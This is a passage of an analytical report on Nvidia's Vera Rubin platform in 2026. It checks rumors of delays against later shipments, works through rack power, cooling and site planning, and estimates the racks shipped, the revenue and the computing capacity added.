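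TrendForce later estimated that HBM4 would not reach volume production before the end of the first quarter of 2026, and one suggested cause was that Nvidia had raised its requirements. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay*, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that the memory makers were on track for production shipments "in the second half of this year". The headline implies that this meant 2025. If so, the denial was wrong, judging by the dates the suppliers later gave for volume shipments. If the spokesperson meant 2026, the reply did not contradict TrendForce's estimate.

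In March, Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that Nvidia had reduced the number of Rubin wafers entering production because HBM4 supply was below expectations. The newspaper cited unnamed people in the supply chain, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Rubin GPU Faces Possible Delay As HBM4 Supply Falls Short*. The report is plausible, since compute dies without memory would sit in storage.

TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) put a number on the problem on 8 April. It lowered Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29 to 22 percent. It blamed HBM4 validation, the change to ConnectX-9 network chips, higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling. TrendForce also cut its forecast for the growth of total high-end shipments from 26.8 to about 26 percent, so the number of Rubin GPUs it expected fell by a quarter:

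(0.22 × 1.26) ÷ (0.29 × 1.268) = 0.75

This forecast covered volume for the year, so Nvidia could ship a quarter fewer GPUs than TrendForce had expected and still start on time.

The most alarming rumors appeared around May in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors*, which gathered claims from the analyst Jeff Pu and social media accounts. One claim was that trouble with the base die, the bottom layer of a memory stack, kept SK hynix's and Micron's memory from reaching full speed. Another was that a two-piece heat spreader, the metal lid that carries heat from the chips to the cooling system, had warped too much in high-volume production, and that the change to a single piece had delayed mass production. Nvidia was also said to be replacing an unstable heat-conducting material under the lid.

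Mujtaba mixed these claims with others about Rubin Ultra, the version planned for 2027, which would supposedly have two compute dies per package instead of four. The article also puts Rubin Ultra's mass production in September and its racks in October. These dates can hardly be right, because Mujtaba elsewhere expects Rubin Ultra in 2027 or 2028, and they fit the standard Rubin much better.

A few days later, *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors, First Shipments Rolling Out In July* (Mujtaba, 2026) relayed a more optimistic report from Taiwan's Economic Daily. According to that report, Nvidia had settled the production version with its manufacturers, trial production would start in June, and shipments to Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would start in July. Mujtaba concluded that the earlier rumors were either untrue or out of date, but the final production version could just as well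 have a new heat spreader. The article also prices a rack at $180 million, which makes sense only in Taiwan dollars (about 6 million US dollars).

### The gap between generations

Factories wind down an old product before its replacement reaches full volume, and server makers can lose revenue in between. *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reports that in late June suppliers expected this transition to end within the second quarter and business to pick up from the third.

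By 25 August the Taiwanese server makers were still waiting for volume production. *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) reported that they were filling the gap with Blackwell racks, ordinary servers and machines built around Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. The gap therefore seems to have lasted longer than suppliers hoped in June, and the large July shipments that Economic Daily forecast are unlikely to have happened.

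Still, Nvidia had said on 31 May that production shipments would begin in the fall, so the lack of them in August was no sign that it would miss that date.

### The Kyber rack and Huang's denial

In early July, SemiAnalysis reported a delay of more than a year to Kyber, the rack in which Nvidia planned to join 144 Rubin Ultra packages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes the suspected cause, a circuit board that connects the compute trays to the switches. Trade analyses describe a board with 78 layers, an area of nearly a square meter, and gaps of 25 micrometers or less between its wires. The board would replace more than 20,000 cables. SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had canceled a stopgap made of two ordinary racks placed back to back because large customers objected.

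Tom's Hardware noted that the report did not apply to the 2026 racks, which use Nvidia's existing rack design, Oberon. 龙's Chinese report on the posts, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, said SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to make up for Kyber by selling many more Oberon racks. Tu (2026) found in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on Nvidia's chip plans.

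Huang told reporters at an event in Tokyo that the reports of delay were "not true" and said, "Vera Rubin is already in production. Giant amounts of production incoming." *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026) dates the event to 15 July. *黄仁勋回怼SemiAnalysis的产品延期论，称英伟达Vera Rubin将按计划向客户交付* (杨) links the denial to the SemiAnalysis report and adds that Huang gave no timetable.

Huang thus answered a claim about Kyber with a statement about Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* reported that he had not addressed the 144-GPU rack, possibly because he was not asked about it. Nvidia's only other reply to the website was "Our roadmap is intact", which could refer to the original schedule or a revised one. SemiAnalysis's claim about Kyber and Huang's statement about the racks due in 2026 could both be correct.

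### How similar reports about Blackwell turned out

In August 2024 the news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by three months or more. Nvidia replied that customers were getting samples and that production was on track to increase in the second half of the year. Later that month, Kress told analysts that Nvidia had changed the GPU's mask, the stencil for printing circuits, to raise the yield. In October, Huang acknowledged the flaw and said it was entirely Nvidia's fault.

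In May 2024 Nvidia expected Blackwell production to ramp in the quarter ending in October. The ramp came one quarter later, with $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. The Information was right about the flaw and roughly right about the delay. Nvidia's reply was also accurate, because "the second half of the year" allowed for a delay of that length. SemiAnalysis attributed the flaw to parts of the package that expand by different amounts when heated. Uneven expansion can also make a package warp, so the rumor about Rubin's heat spreader was at least plausible.

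The racks had separate problems. In November 2024, The Information reported that racks with 72 Blackwell GPUs were overheating and that Nvidia had repeatedly asked suppliers to change the design. Nvidia called such changes normal. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that suppliers had fixed the overheating, leaks in the liquid cooling and faulty connections between chips. Mujtaba was therefore too generous in saying that Blackwell reached volume production "on time".

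These cases suggest that detailed reports of faults at Nvidia are often true, and that the faults cause delays of months rather than years. The sample is small, though, and people are more likely to remember rumors that came true than those that didn't. Rubin also had an advantage over Blackwell because suppliers had already debugged its rack design.

### What the shipments settled

| Claim | Product | Status in December 2026 |
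|---|---|---|
| Only limited volume in 2026 (Fubon) | Rubin | Refuted |
| Memory slower than planned (Chu and colleagues, Mujtaba) | Rubin | Confirmed by Nvidia's lower figure |
| A quarter fewer GPUs in 2026 than first expected (TrendForce) | Rubin | Open |
| Warped heat spreader and later production (Mujtaba) | Rubin | Open |
| Two dies instead of four (Mujtaba, SemiAnalysis) | Rubin Ultra | Open |
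| Delay to 2028 (SemiAnalysis) | Kyber rack | Open |

Fubon's forecast was wrong, since Nvidia now reports more than 1,000 racks a month. Shipments don't show whether the story about the heat spreader was true, because they would look the same whether Nvidia had fixed the part or never had a problem with it. The rumored schedule, with racks in October, was close to Nvidia's own anyway. TrendForce's forecast is hard to check because Nvidia doesn't publish how many GPUs of each generation it ships. Sales of NVL72 racks are not evidence for or against the claims about Rubin Ultra and Kyber, which are about hardware for 2027 and later.

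In the summer of 2026, the most reliable statements were those about sales already made, such as Samsung's about HBM4 for Vera Rubin. Nvidia's forecast of fall shipments was also useful, because it was narrower than the half-year window given in February and was made much closer to production. The server makers' accounts deserved attention because companies seldom exaggerate a gap in their own business.

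The rumors about memory speed were the most credible. Chu and colleagues had named the part and the cause in February, and their estimate proved close. Later reports of memory trouble were consistent with theirs, although they may have drawn on some of the same sources. Huang's denial was good evidence that Nvidia was making Vera Rubin, but not evidence about dates or Kyber.

Of the reports about the 2026 platform, only Fubon's implied that Nvidia would miss its deadline of 31 December. Nvidia would still have kept the promise it made in February even if memory was slow, a lid warped and the first racks slipped from July to October.

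## Preparing a data center and starting the first racks

A Vera Rubin rack needs liquid cooling and draws far more power than most older data centers can supply to one cabinet. Operators therefore have to start preparing a building long before the first rack arrives.

### Rack power

NVIDIA's planning guide for data centers rates the NVL72 rack at 227 kilowatts when the GPUs run at MaxP, the higher of their two default settings. This figure is the thermal design power, which engineers use to plan wiring and cooling, and actual consumption is usually lower. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a site plan from the server maker Supermicro, also sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. Gigabyte, another server maker, lists up to 240 kilowatts for its version of the rack.

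The rating fits what is known about the parts. The 72 GPUs draw 166 kilowatts at 2.3 kilowatts each, which leaves 61 kilowatts for everything else. The 36 Vera CPUs can draw 16 of those, and the other 45 go to switches, network chips, storage and losses in power conversion. At the lower setting of 1.8 kilowatts each (MaxQ), the GPUs draw 130 kilowatts, and the whole rack would draw about 191 kilowatts if the other parts drew the same power as before.

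A site's supply also has to run the cooling and cover losses in transformers and wiring. In a sample budget for a 100-megawatt site, NVIDIA sets aside 20 megawatts for such overhead. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site has 8 megawatts left for equipment:

8,000 kW ÷ 227 kW = 35 racks

The actual number of racks is a little lower, because storage and the switches between racks also need power. Supermicro plans for 16 racks in 5 megawatts, or 32 in 10. On its product page, NVIDIA promises 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts, or about 55 racks in 10. NVIDIA assumes the use of its power-management software, MaxLPS, and its figure leaves only 180 kilowatts per rack, including the rack's share of the overhead.

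| Basis | Power per rack | Overhead | Racks in 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rating | 227 kW | 20% of the supply | 35 |
| Full rating | 227 kW | 10% of the supply | 39 |
| Lower GPU setting | About 191 kW | 20% of the supply | 41 |
| Supermicro's site plan | 227 kW | Included in the plan | 32 |
| Nvidia, with MaxLPS | 180 kW with overhead | Included | 55 |

A buyer who wants to run every rack at full power should plan with 32 to 39, depending on how efficient the cooling is.

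### Wiring, floor and network

A reference design for NVL72 sites supplies the racks with 480-volt alternating current, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the cables can be thinner, but a rack at its full rating still draws about 270 amperes on a three-phase supply. The designers checked the wiring and airflow in computer simulations, which can reveal design errors but not badly fitted connectors.

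The load also swings abruptly, because thousands of GPUs start and finish calculations together. Capacitors in each rack reduce the steepest swings, a feature Nvidia calls Intelligent Power Smoothing. Batteries can similarly smooth the load of a whole site. In October, *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Nvidia had begun to qualify batteries and liquid-cooling equipment from companies such as Tesla, Hitachi Energy and Vertiv. The first racks were already running by then, so their operators had to choose this equipment without the help of Nvidia's qualification program.

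An older building may be unsuitable because the racks are so heavy. A Blackwell NVL72 rack puts about 1.4 tonnes on less than a square meter of floor, and Huang says in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the March GTC keynote that the rack "seems to get heavier every year". Engineers have to check that the floor, and the ramps and elevators leading to it, can bear the weight.

Workers also have to cable each rack's 144 connections to the network between racks. CoreWeave uses InfiniBand for most clusters. For customers who need larger clusters, it offers Ethernet in a layout that can connect more than 120,000 GPUs. Its new Ethernet switches are liquid-cooled, so the coolant pipes have to reach the networking racks too.

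### How 45 °C water cools a chip

Water at 45 °C can cool a chip because a chip under load is hotter than that. The coolant, three parts water and one part propylene glycol, runs through metal plates on the processors. It enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. A liter of this mixture absorbs about 4 kilojoules for each degree it warms, so a rack that draws 227 kilowatts needs nearly six liters a second.

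The coolant then passes through a coolant distribution unit, a heat exchanger that transfers its heat to a separate loop of pipes in the building. Supermicro sells one that handles 1.8 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). That is enough for seven racks at their full rating.

The building's loop carries the heat to dry coolers outdoors, which work like a car's radiator. They need no refrigeration as long as the outside air is sufficiently cooler than the liquid. Suppose the two transfers, from loop to loop and from loop to air, together need a temperature difference of 10 °C. Coolant at 45 °C requires air no warmer than 35 °C, which many places seldom exceed. Coolant at 25 °C would require air no warmer than 15 °C, so the site would need chillers (large refrigeration machines) for much of the year.

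Whether a site needs chillers depends on its climate. In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Nvidia's cooling director Ali Heydari says that sites in some climates might need them for "maybe 1% of the year". According to Nvidia's planning guide, however, a site in Ireland may need supplementary cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year, with chillers in the hottest conditions. An operator who needs chillers for three days a year still has to buy them and have enough power to run them, so the saving is mostly in electricity rather than equipment.

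Warm coolant does not reduce the power that the chips draw. The pumps and the dry coolers' fans also still have to run, and the building needs a separate, colder loop for support equipment that relies on air cooling. Nvidia's statement that the Rubin generation is fully liquid-cooled applies only to the servers.

Water savings also depend on the site's cooling design. Nvidia says that using dry coolers instead of cooling towers, which evaporate water, can cut a site's cooling water from about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year to almost nothing. But Supermicro's plan for Vera Rubin sites includes cooling towers, so buying these racks does not guarantee the saving.

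The cooling parts inside a rack cost little compared with its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley of $55,710 for a Vera Rubin rack and $49,860 for its predecessor. The article calls this a 17 percent increase, but the amounts differ by only 12 percent. The Vera Rubin figure is about 1 percent of the roughly $6 million that the Taiwanese press has reported as the price of a rack. The pipes, pumps and dry coolers in the building cost extra.

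### What the two-hour claim measures

At GTC in March, Huang showed the new system with its cables gone and said, "What used to take two days to install now takes two hours." He was probably describing work in the factory, because his next sentence was about "manufacturing cycle time", but he did not say what had been timed. A rack delivered to a data center may therefore take longer than two hours to get ready.

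Nvidia's March figures for assembling one compute tray, nearly two hours before and five minutes now, support this reading. For the 18 trays in a rack, they add up to:

18 × 2 hours = 36 hours

18 × 5 minutes = 1.5 hours

Adding the nine switch trays and some time to slide everything into the frame brings these totals close to Huang's figures of two days and two hours. If he calculated them this way, they cover assembling a rack's trays but not testing, transport, or any step at the customer's site.

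In July, Nvidia gave the new assembly time for a tray as one minute instead of five. Workers may have become faster, or Nvidia may have timed fewer steps. The difference hardly matters to a buyer, because even at five minutes a tray, assembly no longer delays a rack.

The new tray simplifies the coolant connections as well as the electrical ones. Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* describes a coolant manifold (a pipe with several outlets) next to the circuit board in the middle of the tray, with standard connectors on both sides. Fewer connections made by hand should also mean fewer leaks and loose contacts, and a technician can replace a broken part faster. The tray has no cables, but the rack still has copper cables at the back, and workers still have to connect it to power, coolant and the network.

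### Fitting more racks into the same power supply

Operators usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at once. This is safe but wasteful, because racks seldom all peak together. In an example from Nvidia, racks with a combined reservation of 540 kilowatts leave 170 unused, enough for one more rack.

MaxLPS, short for "Maximum Land Power Shell", is Nvidia's set of design rules and software for sites with a fixed power supply. The operator sets a power budget for a group of racks. The software measures how much power each GPU uses, lowers the limit for those that need less and raises it for those that need more. Nvidia says the software repeats this every few seconds and sends the new limits to a management chip in each server.

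Nvidia projects that MaxLPS will allow up to 40 percent more Rubin GPUs within the same power budget. This requires 45 °C cooling, because part of the extra power comes from running chillers less. The 40,000 GPUs that Nvidia promises for 100 megawatts appear to include the full 40 percent. Without that increase, the number would be about 28,600, or just under 40 racks per 10 megawatts, which matches racks running at their full rating with 10 percent overhead. Fitting 40,000 GPUs with the same overhead leaves each rack only about 162 kilowatts on average, well below the 191 kilowatts of the lower GPU setting.

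In Nvidia's own test on Vera Rubin racks running the language model DeepSeek-R1, the software cut the power reserved for each rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without reducing output. That makes room for 35 percent more racks on the same power. The starting point of 136 kilowatts is far below the rating of 227, so Nvidia evidently began with a reservation that already suited this workload. An operator with a heavier or more varied load could gain much less.

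An outside test by Lambda, a cloud company, gave a smaller gain. Lambda ran 19 servers on a power budget meant for 16 and got 24 percent more tokens, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达展示DSX MaxLPS技术，AI工厂每兆瓦token吞吐量最高提升40%* (2026). The 19 servers filled five racks, so they were not NVL72 systems, which have 18 compute trays in each rack. The server count rose only 19 percent, so something else, perhaps better settings for each GPU, must have added to the gain.

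The operator mainly gives up the ability to run every GPU at full power at once. This matters little when serving many users, whose requests peak at different times, but more in training, where all the GPUs work hard together and each step finishes only when the slowest one does. Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less headroom, and advises sites that start with training to install fewer racks at first and add more as their work shifts to inference.

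Speed also varies more between servers. NVIDIA's *Inference power pilot*, a guide for trying out the software, warns that the limits can differ even between servers running the same work. It tells operators to measure response times on each server as well as total output. A cloud company that promises customers a fixed speed would need to know the speed of its slowest server.

The operator also has to pay for the extra capacity in advance. Nvidia's guide says to build the floor space, cooling and network for the full number of racks from the start. The wiring and cooling at each rack must still handle the full 227 kilowatts, because any rack may reach it. Only the building's main water loop can be sized for the lower GPU setting. Circuit breakers are still essential, because the software responds to power emergencies only on a "best-effort basis".

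The software is also unfinished. Nvidia offers its central part, Dynamic Power Software, as a developer preview and says not to use it in production except in an authorized collaboration. The trial it describes runs four Blackwell racks on a power budget for three. The figure for a 100-megawatt site on Nvidia's product page therefore depends on software that most customers should not yet rely on. Until that changes, a buyer should treat the 40 percent as possible later growth and sign contracts for the smaller number of racks.

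### The first racks

| Operator | Date in 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | By 16 March | First rack running at Azure |
| CoreWeave | By 1 June | First rack started and validated |
| Google Cloud | By 21 July | First outside customer testing its software |
| Nebius | By late July | First rack delivered to Finland |
| CoreWeave | Early September | First customer started a cluster |
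| Nscale | November | First servers switched on |

In the keynote on 16 March, Huang said that the first Vera Rubin rack was already running at Microsoft Azure. Nvidia had shipped its first samples only about three weeks earlier, so installation can be quick when the building is ready and Nvidia's engineers can help. Huang did not say what the rack was doing, and it was very likely only a test system at that stage.

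CoreWeave's case is the best documented. CoreWeave (2026) announced on 1 June that it was the first AI cloud provider to have a "fully validated and operational" rack, built from Dell's PowerEdge XE9812 servers. This is consistent with Huang's account, because a rack can run before it is fully validated, and CoreWeave may not count Microsoft as an AI cloud provider. Later that month, CoreWeave described the milestone as having validated the rack and "successfully run diagnostics". A rack at that stage still needs more work before it can serve customers.

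Much of CoreWeave's preparation was for faults that affect more than one rack. Several racks often share a coolant distribution unit, so a leak or repair at one rack could force the operator to stop them all. CoreWeave built a valve assembly called Valvey that measures flow, temperature and pressure at each rack, detects leaks and can cut off one rack while its neighbors keep running. A controller called Racky, at the top of the rack, collects readings from the power and cooling sensors and operates the valves. Other software finds failing servers and moves their work elsewhere. One rack could run without most of this, but staff could not monitor hundreds of racks manually.

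In July, CoreWeave published a first speed test on the new hardware. Its first customer for the hardware was Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, which started its own cluster in early September and tested its models. Patrizio (2026) reported this in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* on 1 October, when CoreWeave was presenting the platform as part of its cloud.

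It took about three months to go from a validated rack to a customer's cluster. Some of that time went into testing and software, but CoreWeave also had to wait for more racks because Nvidia did not expect production shipments until the fall. Supermicro did not announce that it had begun shipping its version until late September. Chen Goldberg, who heads engineering at CoreWeave, said the aim was to bring new systems into production within days. The first installation doesn't show whether CoreWeave can do that, and the time later racks take will be a better test.

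Google Cloud gave an outside customer access earlier. By 21 July, the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence had early access to Vera Rubin and was testing the infrastructure for its reinforcement learning. Its co-founder Lasse Espeholt said the company was "up and running almost immediately". This customer's account is better evidence than a cloud company's list of installed hardware, but it appeared in an Nvidia announcement and describes tests, not a finished service.

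Nscale, a British cloud company, switched on its first Vera Rubin servers in November. Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* reports that these servers are also Dell machines, that Nscale did not say which site they are in, and that more will follow in the coming months. Nscale plans its main deployment, of more than 100,000 GPUs in Europe, for 2027. That is about 1,400 racks, which at their full rating would draw 315 megawatts, not counting cooling. The November launch shows Nscale can run the hardware, but the date of the larger deployment will depend mostly on buildings and power.

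These early racks also provide little evidence about Nvidia's complete site design, called DSX, which includes MaxLPS. In late October, CoreWeave, Nscale and Google Cloud were still planning to adopt DSX, according to *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* (Gibson, 2026).

Doing more of the work in a factory also shortens the work on site. A prefabricated container announced on 1 December holds seven NVL72 racks, or 504 GPUs, which together draw up to 1.6 megawatts. Its builders can connect and test the racks in the factory, where a faulty pipe is easier to fix, while other workers prepare the site. The customer still needs a grid connection, a way to release the heat and a network link, so a container saves little time where the grid connection takes years.

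## Counting what was shipped and who received it

When Nvidia announced this container on 1 December, it had been shipping production racks for more than three months. The date of the first shipment is enough to judge whether Nvidia kept its February promise. The number of racks shipped since then is harder to determine, because Nvidia publishes only rounded revenue and a minimum monthly count.

### The date of the first production shipment

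Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin at least four months before its deadline. On 26 August 2026, in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said, "We commenced production shipments of Vera Rubin earlier this month." The first production units therefore left between 1 and 26 August, within the promised window of July to December and a little before the fall date Nvidia had given in May. In February, Kress had said Nvidia was on track to "commence production shipments", so she was reporting the same milestone she had promised.

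Nvidia has not given the exact day shipments began, but later evidence supports August. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reprints the company's results for the quarter that began on 27 July, which list the start of NVL72 shipments among that quarter's events. Nvidia also booked nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue by 25 October, which would have been very hard if shipments had started much later than August.

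Taiwanese server makers were still waiting for volume production on 25 August, the day before Kress spoke. Both accounts can be true if the first shipments were small. A handful of racks was enough to meet Kress's promise as worded, so the August date alone is little indication of volume.

Nvidia's lists of partners with running racks don't show when the shipments took place. In its August results release, Nvidia reported racks running at partners, which Verdict identifies as CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius. The November release lists the same five. Some of them had racks before August, including CoreWeave, which had validated one by 1 June. Those early racks must have been samples or other pre-production units.

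### What Nvidia meant by "production"

Nvidia had been describing Rubin as in production for seven months before it shipped a production rack. At CES on 5 January, it announced that Rubin was "in full production" and that partners would offer products based on it in the second half of the year. The first customer samples came seven weeks later, so Nvidia must have meant that factories were making the chips.

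| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's wording | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | "in full production" | Factories were making chips |
| 16 March | "in full production" | Factories were making seven kinds of chip |
| 31 May | "ramping into full production" | Server makers were building complete systems |
| 26 August | "commenced production shipments" | The first finished units had left for customers |
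| 17 November | "has shipped" | Nvidia had sold racks in volume |

The May wording comes from a release titled *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Ramps Into Full Production*, which concerned complete systems and not only chips.

A product can also be in "full production" before Nvidia ships it in volume. On the August call, Kress said that the Groq 3 LPX rack was in full production and, in the next sentence, that Nvidia expected to ship it in volume later that quarter. Nvidia seems to use the phrase once a product has left development and factories make it on their regular lines. To find out whether customers have a product, a reader can look for the word "shipped" and ignore "production".

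Customers use "production" differently, to mean that a machine is doing real work. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin "into production" in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. 박's report of Buck's talk on 1 December instead counts the month from when Nvidia built the first production rack to when it was delivered, which would mean Nvidia built that rack in July or early August.

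The two accounts may come from one Nvidia number that someone misunderstood. Kerravala's version would be more useful to a buyer because it covers the time after delivery, but Nvidia has not named a company that achieved that time. CoreWeave, with very early hardware, took about three months.

### Revenue in the first quarter of shipments

In August, Kress forecast that Vera Rubin would account for about 20 percent of data-center revenue in the quarter ending on 25 October. Nvidia expected $108 billion in total revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* assumed that data centers would bring in their usual 92 percent of this:

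$108 billion × 0.92 × 0.20 = $19.9 billion

The outcome was very close to the forecast. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang's resignation on 12 November, told analysts that the platform had brought in nearly $20 billion, according to a Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Vera Rubin made up about 17 percent of all revenue and a little under 19 percent of data-center revenue. The share was slightly below the forecast because older products sold better than Nvidia had expected.

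Data-center revenue rose by $18.6 billion from the previous quarter, slightly less than Vera Rubin brought in. Vera Rubin must have earned almost nothing before August, so it accounted for all of the growth, and other data-center sales were flat or slightly down.

Nvidia calls this the fastest product ramp in its history, which is correct in dollars. As a share of sales, however, Blackwell took over from its predecessor faster than Vera Rubin is doing. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the first quarter of its ramp, about 31 percent of data-center revenue at a time when Nvidia was a much smaller company. Higher prices also help Vera Rubin. Kress said Nvidia can earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of data center with Vera Rubin, compared with $25 billion with Blackwell, so part of the record comes from higher revenue per unit of power rather than more hardware.

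The $20 billion is a spoken, rounded figure, and Nvidia does not break down its published revenue by platform. Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, reports that Nvidia postponed its formal quarterly filing, which it usually makes on the day of the results, to "the coming weeks". The delay gives little reason to doubt the Vera Rubin figure, which fits both the earlier forecast and the rise in total revenue.

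For the quarter that ends on 31 January 2027, Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent. That is 12 percent more than in the previous quarter, but most of the increase comes from the extra week:

$115.8 billion ÷ 13 weeks = $8.9 billion a week

$130 billion ÷ 14 weeks = $9.3 billion a week

Weekly revenue would rise by only about 4 percent. Vera Rubin sales could grow much faster if the platform replaces Blackwell in customers' orders, but the company-wide total will not show that growth.

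### Racks a month, and the report of 1,000 a day

Ian Buck gave the first count of racks on 1 December at an Nvidia conference in Washington, where he said the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is at least 72,000 GPUs a month, which 박 calculates need 576,000 stacks of HBM4 memory.

Vera Rubin output is still well below Blackwell's peak. In August 2025, Kress put Blackwell output at about 1,000 racks a week, or some 4,300 a month. Even if the true number of Vera Rubin racks is 50% higher than Buck's minimum, Nvidia is making them at about a third of that rate. The ramp seems to have a long way to go, which is normal less than four months after the first shipment.

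A July press report that forecast output of up to 1,000 racks a day, worth $630 billion a quarter, cannot be right. That sum is more than five times Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter when shipments began. There would not have been enough electricity either. At that rate, Nvidia would ship 90,000 racks in a 90-day quarter, and at 227 kilowatts each they would draw about 20 gigawatts. Kress said in August that Nvidia's partners among the neoclouds, the smaller AI cloud companies, would have 8 gigawatts in total by the end of 2026, after years of building.

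Huang gave no number in his quoted remark in Tokyo that month. The reported figure may have come from Kress's 1,000 a week for Blackwell, with "week" changed to "day", but that is a guess. Anyone could have spotted the error by comparing the $630 billion with Nvidia's published revenue.

### What a rack brings in

The July report is more useful for its price than for its count. A revenue of $630 billion for 90,000 racks implies $7 million each. At that price, Buck's minimum comes to:

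1,000 racks × 3 months × $7 million = $21 billion a quarter

This is close to the nearly $20 billion that Nvidia reported, but partly by luck. Buck's rate applies to late November or December, while the revenue comes from a quarter that began before the first production rack had shipped. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average selling price with its results, so outsiders can't do the calculation exactly.

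Kress's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt allows a separate estimate, which depends on how many racks a gigawatt can run. Nvidia's product page implies about 5,600. A site that runs every rack at its full rating and loses 20 percent of its power to overhead can support only 3,500 per gigawatt. Kress said SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus, near Piketon in southern Ohio, would have 4.25 gigawatts and could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, which is 4,900 racks per gigawatt.

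| Basis | Revenue per rack | Racks for $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the Taiwanese press | $6 million | 3,300 |
| July report | $7 million | 2,900 |
| $40 billion per gigawatt, product page | $7.2 million | 2,800 |
| $40 billion per gigawatt, Portsmouth | $8.2 million | 2,450 |
| $40 billion per gigawatt, full rating | $11.4 million | 1,750 |

The estimates based on gigawatts overstate the price of an NVL72 rack, because Kress's $40 billion also covers the network between racks and the Groq LPU, which many customers will not buy. Nvidia attributes the $20 billion to the Rubin platform, not to NVL72 racks alone, so it may include Vera CPUs sold separately, eight-GPU boards and network equipment. Any of these would lower the number of racks.

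Timing adds to the uncertainty because Nvidia sells much of the hardware to server makers, who finish the racks and sell them on. Nvidia can therefore book revenue before a complete rack leaves the factory. If $20 billion meant 2,900 racks, Nvidia would have averaged more than 1,000 a month from the start of August, even though the server makers were still waiting for volume late that month. Possible explanations are that some revenue was booked before the racks were finished, that each rack brought in more than $7 million, or that Buck's "more than 1,000" was a cautious description of a much higher rate.

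The quarter's revenue corresponds to an estimated 1,500 to 3,500 racks. That range is wide, but it rules out both a rate of 1,000 racks a day and the possibility that Nvidia had shipped only a few dozen to keep its promise. The conversion from revenue to racks will change in 2027, because Kress announced price increases that take effect in the quarter starting in February.

### How much computing power this adds

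A Rubin GPU has a peak of 17.5 petaflops in dense FP8, so the racks from one month at Buck's minimum add up to:

72,000 GPUs × 17.5 petaflops = 1.26 million petaflops

One thousand Vera Rubin racks can perform 1.26 × 10²¹ operations a second in dense FP8, an 8-bit number format. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures the world's AI computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the same format, so one Rubin GPU counts as almost nine H100s and 1,000 racks count as about 640,000.

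At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, or about 3 × 10²² operations a second. A month of Vera Rubin shipments would add roughly 4 percent to that stock. It would add a smaller percentage to today's stock, because companies bought many Blackwell GPUs and other chips during 2026.

Using Nvidia's headline figure of 50 petaflops per GPU, which is for sparse NVFP4 computation, would make the same 1,000 racks appear to add 12 percent, overstating the increase nearly threefold. Even the dense FP8 figure overstates Rubin's advantage for some work. Memory bandwidth limits decode, the stage in which a model generates its reply, and Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second is only 5.7 times the H100's 3.35. For decode, 1,000 racks are therefore worth closer to 410,000 H100s.

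These figures are for capacity shipped, some of which will sit in warehouses or half-finished buildings for a while. At their full rating, 1,000 racks draw 227 megawatts, not counting cooling and other overhead. Kress expected the neocloud partners to grow from about 3 gigawatts to 8 during 2026, an average of more than 400 megawatts a month. They were evidently installing hardware faster than Nvidia is shipping Vera Rubin racks, and the large cloud companies also build their own sites. Power therefore need not hold back most racks at the present shipping rate, though it could at several times that rate.

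### Who receives the racks

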